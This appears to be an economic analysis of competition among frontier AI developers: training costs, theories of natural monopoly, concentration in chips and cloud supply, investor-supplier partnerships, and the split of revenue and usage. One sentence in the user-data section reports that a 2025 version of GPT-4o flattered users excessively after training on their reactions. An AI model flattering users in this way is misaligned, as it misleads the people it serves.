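The most reliable figures for 2026 are for money raised. Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round in February, and Reuters reported a $110 billion round at OpenAI the same month. The companies also need money for staff and for chips to serve customers, so neither sum is a training cost.

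The cost of one training run also understates a frontier developer's spending, because the developer must pay for experiments, failed runs, data and researchers too. Critics of DeepSeek's $5 million figure made this point. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's published figure also leaves out such costs, and that others can now build a model like V3 without repeating the research. Their reply holds for developers trying to match existing models, but developers at the frontier still have to pay for new research.

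Training costs seem to have grown roughly in line with the market, as Sutton's theory predicts. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that customers spent $3 billion on generative AI in 2023, so GPT-4's training cost was about 3% of the market. GPT-5's supposed training cost is 4% to 8% of OpenAI's revenue for 2025, and a smaller percentage of the whole market. On these figures, training costs rose five- to tenfold in two years, while customer spending rose at least fourfold. This is only a rough check, because the figure for GPT-5 is speculation.

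The number of developers predicted by the free-entry formula depends heavily on which costs count as sunk and how large a market investors expect. If the market is worth $13 billion, an underestimate that counts only OpenAI's revenue, a sunk cost of $1 billion leaves room for between three and four developers. A sunk cost of $5 billion, which allows for research and failed runs, leaves room for fewer than two. But investors are paying for a share of the future market. If they expect it to be ten times as large, there is room for eleven developers at the lower sunk cost and five at the higher one.

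### The case against a natural monopoly

Goldstein and Salib argue that a large training cost is no barrier if the market is much larger. By their figures, a developer that spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on serving customers brings in more than $10 billion. They acknowledge that frontier developers lose money, but attribute this mainly to spending on research and growth rather than to past investments that failed to pay off. But a frontier developer that stopped its research would fall behind within months, so research is part of the cost of staying at the frontier.

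One counterargument is that followers can compete without paying the leader's costs. By one estimate, the cost of training a model of a given capability halves every eight months. Performance also rises slowly with compute, so doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If it takes a thousand times as much, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute still gets about 79% of the leader's performance.

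Goldstein and Salib imagine a 19th-century railway whose construction cost halved every eight months. A rival that waited two years could lay the same track for an eighth of the price. The first company would have little time to charge monopoly prices, even if a second line was wasteful.

But at that rate, a six-month delay would save the follower only about 40%, whereas Goldstein and Salib claim that a model as good as the leader's is "cheap" by then. DeepSeek-V3 cost about a twentieth as much as GPT-4, but it came out 21 months later. At the eight-month rate, the cost would have fallen only sixfold in that time. The claim fits better with the faster estimates of catch-up progress. At the median rate of 16-fold a year, a six-month delay cuts the cost to a quarter.

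Goldstein and Salib count roughly four firms at the frontier, so they disagree with Korinek and Vipra more about whether the number matters than about what it is. A leading developer can charge a high price only for work that cheaper models can't do. If most customers need help with emails and routine code, six-month-old models will keep prices down. But a bank that needs a model to find flaws in its software may have only a few suppliers.

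Cheap models from followers could also make it harder for several developers to stay at the frontier. If three-quarters of customer spending went to followers' models, a quarter would be left to pay for frontier training, and the free-entry formula would give half as many frontier developers. Goldstein and Salib see a healthy balance in which short periods of high profit reward the leaders for innovation, and followers then compete those profits away. The balance holds only if those periods last long enough for the leaders to cover the cost of the next model.

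They also describe a possible economy in 2045 in which four AI companies each have $10 trillion in revenue but a profit margin of only about 1%, like a grocery chain. Prices barely cover the cost of running the models, so each company's profit is about $100 billion a year. If the companies had to pay for training out of that profit, none could afford the trillion-dollar models that Korinek and Vipra mention. Training costs would have to grow much more slowly than they have so far, or margins would have to be higher.

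Developers can avoid a ruinous price war if their models suit different people or tasks. Goldstein and Salib note that some users prefer Claude's manner, and that a customer may pay for two models if one is better at mathematics and the other at programming.

The available evidence doesn't show how strong such preferences are. In November 2024, users who compared anonymous answers on the LMSYS leaderboard would have preferred OpenAI's top model to the fourth-ranked one, from Anthropic, about 58% of the time. Korinek and Vipra conclude that the models are close substitutes. But the same result could arise if 58% of users strongly preferred OpenAI's model and 42% strongly preferred Anthropic's. In that case the two companies could charge quite different prices without losing many customers.

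A new AI model has typically led for about seven weeks, whereas a railway company can use its track for decades. Past investment therefore gives established AI developers little protection, and each generation of models gives newcomers another chance. But every developer has to pay again for each generation. A $1 billion model costs $100 million a year if it lasts ten years, but $2 billion a year if the developer must replace it every six months.

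High fixed costs don't produce a monopoly if the first firm can't meet all the demand. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a factory that makes ping-pong balls. Once it reaches capacity, meeting further demand requires a second factory, which a rival may be able to build more cheaply than the first owner.

The example fits AI only partly. A developer that runs out of capacity can copy its model to more chips without training it again, whereas a rival needs both chips and a model. A chip shortage therefore sends customers to rivals while it lasts, but doesn't remove the large developer's cost advantage. That advantage would disappear only if a developer had to pay more for chips or electricity the more it already had.

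### Does user data favour the largest developer?

User data could help the largest developer if more users lead to better models, and better models attract more users. Korinek and Vipra think this feedback exists but say user data is not the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who shows that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind. If a developer learns much more from its first million conversations than from its tenth million, the smaller developer gains more from each new user.

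Goldstein and Salib go further and call user data irrelevant "to a first approximation". Recent models have improved largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Developers need engineers to build these problems, but they don't need many customers. Too much training on users' reactions can also make a model worse. In April 2025, for example, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered its users excessively.

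The argument is strong for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. It is weaker for tasks like giving advice or managing a project, where success is harder to define and records of real use might be more valuable. Goldstein and Salib accept that people may have to help train models for physical jobs, but they expect developers to pay for this help rather than get it free from users.

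Ribera Martínez (2026), in *Computational Presumptions Applied to AI Markets*, distinguishes learning across users from learning within one user. If a developer uses a lawyer's corrections to improve its model for everyone, a large customer base helps it offer new customers a better product. If the model only stores that lawyer's drafting preferences, the lawyer has a reason not to switch, but other customers gain nothing. Ribera Martínez argues that bans on combining data, which regulators designed for older platforms, fit AI badly because they don't account for such differences. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026) likewise calls fears of a data-driven monopoly overstated.

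Collecting data before training may be a greater obstacle for newcomers than getting data from users. Google can draw on YouTube, Meta on Facebook and Instagram, and xAI on X. Other websites have become harder to collect data from. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting programs. Developers can replace some of this material with synthetic data, but generating it takes compute, which newcomers would have to pay for.

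### Which side do events since 2023 support?

Even as costs rose, the number of developers within a year of the leader more than doubled between the start of 2023 and June 2026. Korinek and Vipra take xAI's quick rise into the top three as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could still enter.

These events are evidence against a rapid move to monopoly, but they don't clearly favour either Sutton's theory or Goldstein and Salib's argument about fast following. Sutton's theory would explain why only three developers have held the lead in a growing market, and Goldstein and Salib's argument would explain why a larger group is only a few months behind.

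The richest company can still fall behind. In 2017 Google had money, data centres and the newly invented Transformer design, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. However, both start-ups soon became expensive to run, and large technology companies supplied much of their money.

The free-entry calculation assumes that developers recover their costs from customers, and many don't yet. Investors cover the losses of OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta could give its Llama models away because it earns its money from advertising. Such companies can stay in the market without recovering their costs from customers, so the present number of developers is probably higher than sales alone could support. Korinek and Vipra suspect that rising costs played an important part in the 2024 deals for the teams of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI.

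### How could one tell the theories apart?

The clearest test is whether the number of developers near the frontier grows as total revenue grows. It needs a fixed standard, such as all developers within six months of the leader on the same index. The theories would lead one to expect different results if revenue grew fourfold:

| Theory | Number near the frontier | Spending on training and research |
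|---|---|---|
| Exogenous sunk cost | About doubles | Stays the same for each developer |
| Endogenous sunk cost | Stays about the same | Rises with revenue |
| Natural monopoly or data feedback | Falls towards one | Only the leader can keep increasing it |
| Fast following | Few leaders, many close behind | Followers spend a small fraction of what leaders do |

Research budgets would be better evidence than the cost of single training runs. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept spending a similar percentage of revenue as the market grew, that would support Sutton's argument. If the percentage fell and new developers entered the market, training would look more like an ordinary fixed cost that revenue in a large market can easily cover.

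Comparing developers that have similar compute but very different numbers of users could show how much data feedback matters. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If user data were decisive, OpenAI's models should improve faster than those of rivals with as much compute, especially on tasks without checkable answers.

A funding drought would be a harsher test of how many frontier developers the market can support than continued growth, because developers would have to pay for training out of sales. If four or five independent companies kept training frontier models, the natural-monopoly view would be hard to defend. If only one or two did, the prices of their newest models would show how much competition they still faced from followers, because they could raise prices only if customers were unwilling to use a model several months old.

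## Who controls the chips, data centres and money that new developers need?

A developer with enough money for a frontier training run still needs access to chips and data centres. Most independent developers rent their chips from cloud companies, and five American companies own around 70% of the world's AI computing power. These five depend on Nvidia and on a few specialised manufacturers, one of which has no competitor. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also invest in developers that buy from them, so the firms that supply the chips also provide much of the money.

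### Concentration along the supply chain

Concentration rises steeply from the cloud back to the machines that print chips. Akimitsu calculates an HHI for each stage from 2025 market figures:

| Stage | Largest suppliers | HHI | Effective number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | Top three, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | Top three, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
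| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor, and advanced packaging joins the two into a working unit. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography prints the finest circuits. (Further back still, China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need.)

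Akimitsu squares only the shares of suppliers that a source names individually. Small suppliers that the source groups together count towards the size of the market but add nothing to the index, so each result is a lower bound. In packaging, TSMC's 90% share gives 90² = 8,100. If a single rival held the other 10%, the true figure would be 8,200.

One economist wrote the paper, and its data vary in quality. Akimitsu grades each figure as measured, derived, modelled or a proxy. The cloud figure is a proxy because it uses shares of revenue instead of installed computing capacity. The figures for memory and packaging come from market-research firms. Akimitsu has published the data and code, so anyone can check the arithmetic, but that doesn't make the firms' estimates more reliable. The ranking of the stages is probably still right, because the gaps between most of them are large.

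For AI processors, Akimitsu gives only the leading firm's share, about 86%, which would put the HHI at 7,400 or more. Nvidia's lead looks smaller when measured by computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold the equivalent of over 13 million of its H100 chips, about 65% of the world total of roughly 20 million. The 86% figure may leave out chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres.

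For competition between AI developers, the cloud could be a greater worry than lithography, even though the cloud has a much lower HHI. A failure at ASML or TSMC would hurt almost everyone, but ASML doesn't build AI models, so it gains nothing by favouring one developer over another. Google does build them, and it also rents chips to its rivals. A company in that position might refuse its rivals an input they need or charge them more for it, which economists call foreclosure.

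Higher prices also matter more at some stages than at others. Akimitsu uses the standard result that a small rise in an input's price raises the product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. A part that makes up 1% of a chip's cost could double in price and add only 1% to that cost, but the manufacturer can't finish the chip without it.

The price of computing power matters greatly to AI developers. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on it in the second quarter of 2026, slightly over half of its operating costs. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the early months of that year. If a developer like Anthropic had to pay 30% more for all its computing power, its operating costs would rise by about 16%.

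### Who owns the chips?

Chips differ widely in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power according to manufacturers' specifications. A chip rated at 2.3 times the H100's speed counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Real performance varies with the job.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These companies are known as hyperscalers, meaning they have very large fleets of data centres. In a newsletter on the same data, Epoch AI gave their share as about two-thirds, up from about 60%. Either way, ownership has become somewhat more concentrated while the number of developers has grown.

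Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone has about 25%, mostly in chips of its own design. Meta has roughly 10%, which leaves an average of 12% for each of the other three. Those shares imply an HHI of at least about 1,150, close to Akimitsu's figure for the cloud. All Chinese companies together own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad.

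Many of the remaining chips belong to neoclouds, newer, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. The largest is CoreWeave, and Epoch AI knows of dozens more. Government-backed projects outside the United States accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, although companies rather than governments seem to own most of the chips.

### Who uses them?

The two developers with the most capable models in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, own almost none of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers had for research, training and serving customers in December 2025:

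| Developer | Computing power used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

Among these five alone, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, is about 2,220, the level 4.5 equal-sized firms would produce. That is above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market, but five equal firms would already score 2,000, so the developers are fairly evenly matched. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead.

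The ranges are wide because Epoch has to infer most of the figures. OpenAI's figure is the best supported, since the company disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch converts this power into a number of chips using the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, it made a second estimate of 1.64 million from OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing.

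The figure for Anthropic's computing capacity is based on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, or about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year might explain the difference, or the memo might be wrong.

For DeepMind, the hard part is working out how Google divides up its chips. Google says that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half and 57% of the other. DeepMind's share is then

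$$0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.57 = 0.46$$

of the 3.4 million H100-equivalents that Google had in operation, which gives 1.58 million. Google uses the rest for advertising, search and other services, or rents it to customers that include Anthropic.

### How much room is left for newcomers?

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements on Facebook.

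The five developers' share of the chips in operation depends on how long new chips take to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation, and the developers' 6.1 million made up 38%. If it takes six months, the total falls to about 12 million and the share rises to roughly half.

A newcomer needs only a tiny fraction of the AI chips in operation to train a model that trails the leaders. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took an estimated $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. About 3,100 H100s running at a fifth of their rated speed could do that in three months. Renting them at $1.50 an hour each, a typical price on a long contract in 2025, would cost about $10 million. Experiments would require many more chips, but even twenty times as many would be only 0.4% of those in operation.

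By contrast, a newcomer competing at the frontier would need over 7% of the world's computing power to match what Anthropic had in December 2025. At the same price, this would cost nearly $16 billion a year, or $1.3 billion a month, which is more than Discovery Loop's entire $1.2 billion.

The leaders may also take up much of the remaining room within a few years. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI gives a deliberately simple illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and keep growing at these rates. After $t$ years their share is

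$$20\% \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

which doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five.

Even then, developers outside the top two would together have nearly 50 times as much computing power as at the start, because the world's total would grow 243-fold over those five years. But the top two would go from having a quarter as much as all the others combined to more than five times as much. A newcomer would find it much harder to match the leaders, although small developers could still train better models each year.

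Neither growth rate is likely to last that long. Hyperscalers have increased their capital spending (money spent on lasting assets such as data centres) by about 70% a year. In 2026 global capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1% of world economic output, and hyperscalers were spending most of their operating profits on it.

Once the leading developers can't take any more of the world's computing power from other users, their own can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that worldwide spending would have to more than double every year for the leaders' computing power to keep quadrupling. If spending can't grow that fast, the leaders' growth will slow, which would give smaller developers some chance to narrow the gap.

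### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Cloud companies have funded much of the leading developers' growth, and have got a good part of that money back in fees for cloud services. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes three such partnerships using confidential documents that the FTC, a US competition authority, obtained through its legal powers. By then Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion.

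The terms differ between partnerships, but the general pattern is this:

1. The cloud company invests in the developer, and receives a large financial stake and certain rights to a share of its revenue.
2. The developer agrees to spend a large portion of the investment on the cloud company's services.
3. The developer gets computing power at a discount, and can sell its models through the cloud company.
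4. The cloud company gets information about the developer's models and finances, and sometimes a right to be consulted or exclusive terms.

FTC staff call this return of money to the investor "circular spending" and suggest that it can reduce the investor's potential losses. For example, a cloud company might invest $10 billion in a developer that spends $8 billion of it on the company's cloud, which costs the company $5 billion to provide. If the developer then failed, the cloud company would lose $7 billion after its $3 billion profit on the service, while an ordinary investor would lose all $10 billion. This could let cloud companies back riskier developers than other investors would.

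The saving depends on the cloud company having spare capacity. If it could have rented those chips to another customer for $8 billion, it has given up that income and still loses $10 billion. Chips were scarce in early 2026, so circular spending probably protected investors less then than it would when chips are plentiful.

FTC staff saw three risks to competition. A cloud company might limit other developers' access to chips to favour its partner. Contracts and technical differences could make it expensive for the partner to move to another cloud. And the cloud company might use what it learns about its partner to improve its own models.

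These are possibilities rather than findings of harm. The documents go only to September 2024, and the staff say their report isn't a formal legal or economic analysis. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the law firm Troutman, noted that the report's influence became uncertain after the change of administration in January 2025.

### Looser ties and larger commitments

Since the FTC's study, the leading developers have spread their business among more suppliers. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, which could invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez* reports that Nvidia could invest up to $10 billion in the same deal. Microsoft already had a stake in OpenAI worth about $135 billion, so it now has an interest in both leading independent developers.

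OpenAI still depended heavily on one supplier in 2025. Close to half of the $34 billion it reportedly spent that year went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Much more is known about Anthropic, because it published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* gives its minimum commitments to the three cloud companies, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives the maximum for SpaceX:

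| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Runs until |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | 2033 |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | not stated |

Treating these sums as market shares gives an HHI of about 2,750, equivalent to between three and four equal-sized suppliers. The comparison is rough because the contracts differ in length and either side can end the SpaceX agreements early. But Anthropic has a wider spread of suppliers than in 2025, when it relied mainly on Amazon and Google.

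All four suppliers develop AI models themselves. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that the cloud companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from its orders. The cloud companies also have a lot to lose if Anthropic fails. Amazon, for example, has invested about $18 billion, though its stake of roughly 9% does not give it control.

Anthropic plans to reduce this dependence with data centres that partners will build and run for it. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic will still depend partly on its present suppliers, because Google may provide up to $20 billion to help finance its infrastructure, and Amazon up to $15 billion. Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, may provide up to $42 billion.

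### Renting from a direct rival

SpaceX began renting computing power to rivals in 2026, after buying xAI. In May it agreed to let Anthropic use Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, and part of the newer Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the terms from SpaceX's prospectus. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google.

SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic partly because it had trouble using the data centre for its own Grok models. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of mismatched chips and delays in connecting it to SpaceX's other data centres. Owning chips didn't make SpaceX a leading AI developer, and Anthropic, which had better models, was willing to pay to use them.

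Anthropic and SpaceX later enlarged the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the new price at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, much more than Anthropic spent on all its computing power in the second quarter of 2026. Either company can give 90 days' notice of termination from January 2027 for one agreement and from March 2027 for the other.

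If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have three months to replace a very large part of its computing power. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *Anthropic, Amended* that this could happen before the planned replacement capacity arrives. SpaceX would lose about $37 billion a year in rent, so it has a good reason to keep Anthropic as a tenant unless it finds another or needs the chips for Grok.

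### Dependence or independence?

OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly have become leading developers without renting chips, because they would have had to raise money for data centres years before they had enough customers to fill them. Microsoft and Amazon own far more chips than either, yet Epoch AI considers their own AI laboratories much less advanced than those at Google and Meta. Renting has let the most successful developers use chips whose owners hadn't built equally good models.

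Renting also lowers the sunk cost of entry, because a developer that fails can stop paying when its contract ends. Under the free-entry formula, cutting the sunk cost to a quarter makes room for twice as many developers.

A developer that rents chips under a long contract it can't cancel avoids building a data centre but takes on much of the same risk, because it has to pay even if its customers leave. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had $54.6 billion in computing commitments that it couldn't cancel, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

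A developer that rents chips also pays more than one whose parent company makes them. The price of a rented Nvidia chip includes both Nvidia's profit and the cloud company's, while DeepMind pays neither when it uses chips that Google designs. Epoch AI cites an estimate that Google's latest chip costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a comparable Nvidia chip, and thinks DeepMind may pay less than half of what OpenAI pays for the same computing power. Google can therefore afford a larger model on the same budget, or charge customers less.

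Competition between suppliers is a developer's main protection against being cut off by any one of them. If Google refused to rent chips to Anthropic, it would lose the income and damage its investment in Anthropic, which could take its business to Amazon or Microsoft. But switching isn't easy, and Anthropic spent years building software that runs on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. A new developer whose software is written for one type of chip may have to rewrite much of it to use another.

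Small developers have more suppliers to choose from than large ones do. Dozens of neoclouds could probably rent out a few thousand chips, but only a handful of companies could supply a million. During a shortage, however, a small developer may have to wait behind customers that have signed ten-year contracts.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's plans that money may not be the immediate limit for the leading developers. But Anthropic is an unusually favourable case, because its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. A neolab without a product can't offer a supplier $100 billion in future rent, so it has to persuade investors to pay for its chips. Some of those investors, such as Nvidia and Google's parent company, sell chips or computing power themselves.

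## How are customers and revenue divided among developers?

Anthropic and OpenAI can promise suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars partly because customers pay them far more than they pay any other independent developer. In May 2026 the two companies received about 89% of the revenue of the leading AI start-ups. Usage is spread much more widely than revenue. On one platform that gives access to many models, the largest provider had about 19% of usage in July 2026, and downloads of open-weight models are even more widely spread.

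### Revenue after Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its prospectus gives detailed accounts. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for July to September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from documents for investors. *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* (Jin) reports revenue of $10 billion for the same quarter. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's, according to Mint.

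Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud partners differently. If a customer buys $100 of AI services through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. For some of these sales, OpenAI records only its own share, about $20 according to Semafor.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) attributes the difference in how the two companies count revenue to who they consider the principal, the company that controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal. The Decoder reports that OpenAI considers Microsoft the principal for sales on Microsoft's cloud. US accounting rules allow both methods.

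The method makes a large difference to OpenAI's total. In September 2026, several outlets put its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that this figure was an attempt to apply Anthropic's method, and that OpenAI's own method gives $50 billion. If OpenAI counts 20% of its partners' sales, the $20 billion difference implies that partners sell about $25 billion of its services a year, of which it counts $5 billion.

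It is less clear how much Anthropic's method adds to its revenue. A source told Axios that leaving out the partners' cut would lower Anthropic's revenue by only 6% to 10%. That fits 2025, when Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million of its nearly $4.6 billion in revenue, according to Business Standard. But cloud partners brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Hindustan Times also reports that Anthropic's fees to sales partners, including the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. That increase alone is about 17% of Anthropic's revenue for the half-year.

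Applying these ratios to the third quarter gives a rough comparison:

| Method | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own | $17 billion | $10 billion | 1.7 |
| Both count partner sales in full | $17 billion | about $14 billion | 1.2 |
| Both leave out what partners receive | about $14 billion | about $8 billion | 1.8 |

The last row also subtracts the 20% of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft, which OpenAI includes in its own figure. Semafor points out that partners' terms vary too much for an exact conversion. Anthropic is ahead by every method, but its lead could be as small as a fifth.

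### How far behind is third place?

OpenAI and Anthropic each earn far more than any other AI start-up. MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026), citing data from The Information, reports that 34 leading AI start-ups had combined annualised revenue of about $80 billion in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic received 89% of this, up 4.5 percentage points from six months earlier, and the other 32 shared the remaining 11%. If the two had equal shares, the HHI would be about 4,000, equivalent to 2.5 equal-sized firms.

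The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* names Perplexity, ElevenLabs and Cognition as the next companies to pass $500 million each in revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 70 times that. Perplexity sells a search service and Cognition a programming tool, so neither is mainly a model developer. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic and the next independent model developer may therefore be even wider.

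Google probably comes third overall, but nobody outside the company can measure its AI revenue well. The data on 34 start-ups leave out listed companies such as Google and Microsoft, as the Korean journalist Chi-gyu Hwang notes. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) cites a narrower estimate from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and an investor in Anthropic. The estimate covers what businesses pay to connect their own software to language models through an application programming interface (API). Anthropic receives 55% of this spending, nearly double OpenAI's share, so Google and all other developers together receive about 17%.

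Pejic argues that this makes Google look smaller than it is, because Google sells much of its AI as part of Google Workspace and Google Cloud. A company that pays for email and documents and gets Gemini with them doesn't show up as a buyer of AI models.

### Who gets used?

Usage on the routing service OpenRouter is far less concentrated than revenue, with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 1,150, according to Akimitsu. The largest provider had about 19% of usage in July 2026, and a dozen providers shared most of the total.

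OpenRouter's data represents the whole market poorly. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) decided against using it in *Economies of Open Intelligence* because it covers a limited range of models and users and is skewed towards models that customers can't get through an API elsewhere. A bank that buys Claude through its Amazon account doesn't need OpenRouter. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through accounts like this, so OpenRouter's data probably understates the biggest developers' share.

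A September 2026 survey of 200 companies by Enterprise Technology Research also found that cheaper models are gaining share. Open-weight models handled more than a third of the companies' tokens, up from 23% a year earlier, and the companies expected 41% within another year. The sample is small, but the rise of over ten percentage points is large. Bloomberg Opinion, which reports the survey, adds that Microsoft and Meta have reduced their internal use of Claude in favour of their own systems to save money.

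OpenAI is well ahead in number of users. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that they make up 8.5% of its weekly users. ChatGPT therefore has nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 90% of whom pay nothing.

### Downloads of open-weight models

Longpre and colleagues measured the use of open-weight models with Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They prepared the data as follows:

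1. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 models account for 97.6% of all downloads.
2. To estimate real use, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. Automated software keeps fetching some old models that hardly anyone uses.
3. In some calculations, they credited downloads of an adapted model to the developer of the original.

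Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. After the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, hobbyists and online groups began to publish their own versions of it. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty rose from about 20% to more than 50%, even when Longpre and colleagues counted downloads of adapted models as the original developer's.

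For models created in the year to August 2025, the largest source of downloads was a community around LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer. This community accounted for 16.4% of downloads, followed by DeepSeek with 9.6%. Based on the shares of the top ten sources, the HHI was between 460 and 570, equivalent to about 18 to 22 equal-sized sources. But the LM Studio community mostly repackages other developers' models, so this figure overstates the number of developers behind the models. Longpre and colleagues warn that the success of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen could be the start of a new consolidation.

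Downloads are only loosely related to use. A student who tries a model once adds as much to the count as a hospital that downloads it once and runs it for thousands of patients. The records also include image, speech and text-classification models, many of which don't compete with Claude or ChatGPT.

### Why does use spread more than revenue?

The measures differ roughly eightfold in how many equal-sized firms they imply:

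| Measure | Largest share | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of 34 AI start-ups, May 2026 | two companies, 89% | about 4,000 | 2.5 |
| Usage on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Downloads of recent open-weight models, to August 2025 | 16.4% | 460–570 | 18–22 |

Price explains much of the difference. If open-weight models handle a share $s$ of all tokens, and their price is a fraction $p$ of what closed models cost, their share of revenue is

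$$r = \frac{sp}{sp + (1 - s)}$$

Open-weight models account for a third of the tokens but, at a tenth of the price of closed models, bring in just under 5% of the revenue. Their developers may receive even less. A customer that runs a downloaded model on its own machines pays for chips and electricity but usually pays the developer nothing. If another company runs the model for the customer, that company can keep the fee.

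The two leaders also charge different prices. The Ornn index, which tracks what customers pay per token after discounts, stood at $0.83 per million tokens for Anthropic and $0.45 for OpenAI in autumn 2026, according to an article that Freedom Bunker republished. If both companies handled the same number of tokens at those prices, Anthropic would receive about 65% of their combined revenue.

Revenue also depends on a small number of very heavy users. The payments company Ramp, which tracks more than 70,000 American businesses, found that 1% of companies account for 80% of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. On average, a company in that top 1% spends about 400 times as much as a company outside it. A developer with a modest share of customers can therefore still earn most of the revenue if the heaviest users prefer its models.

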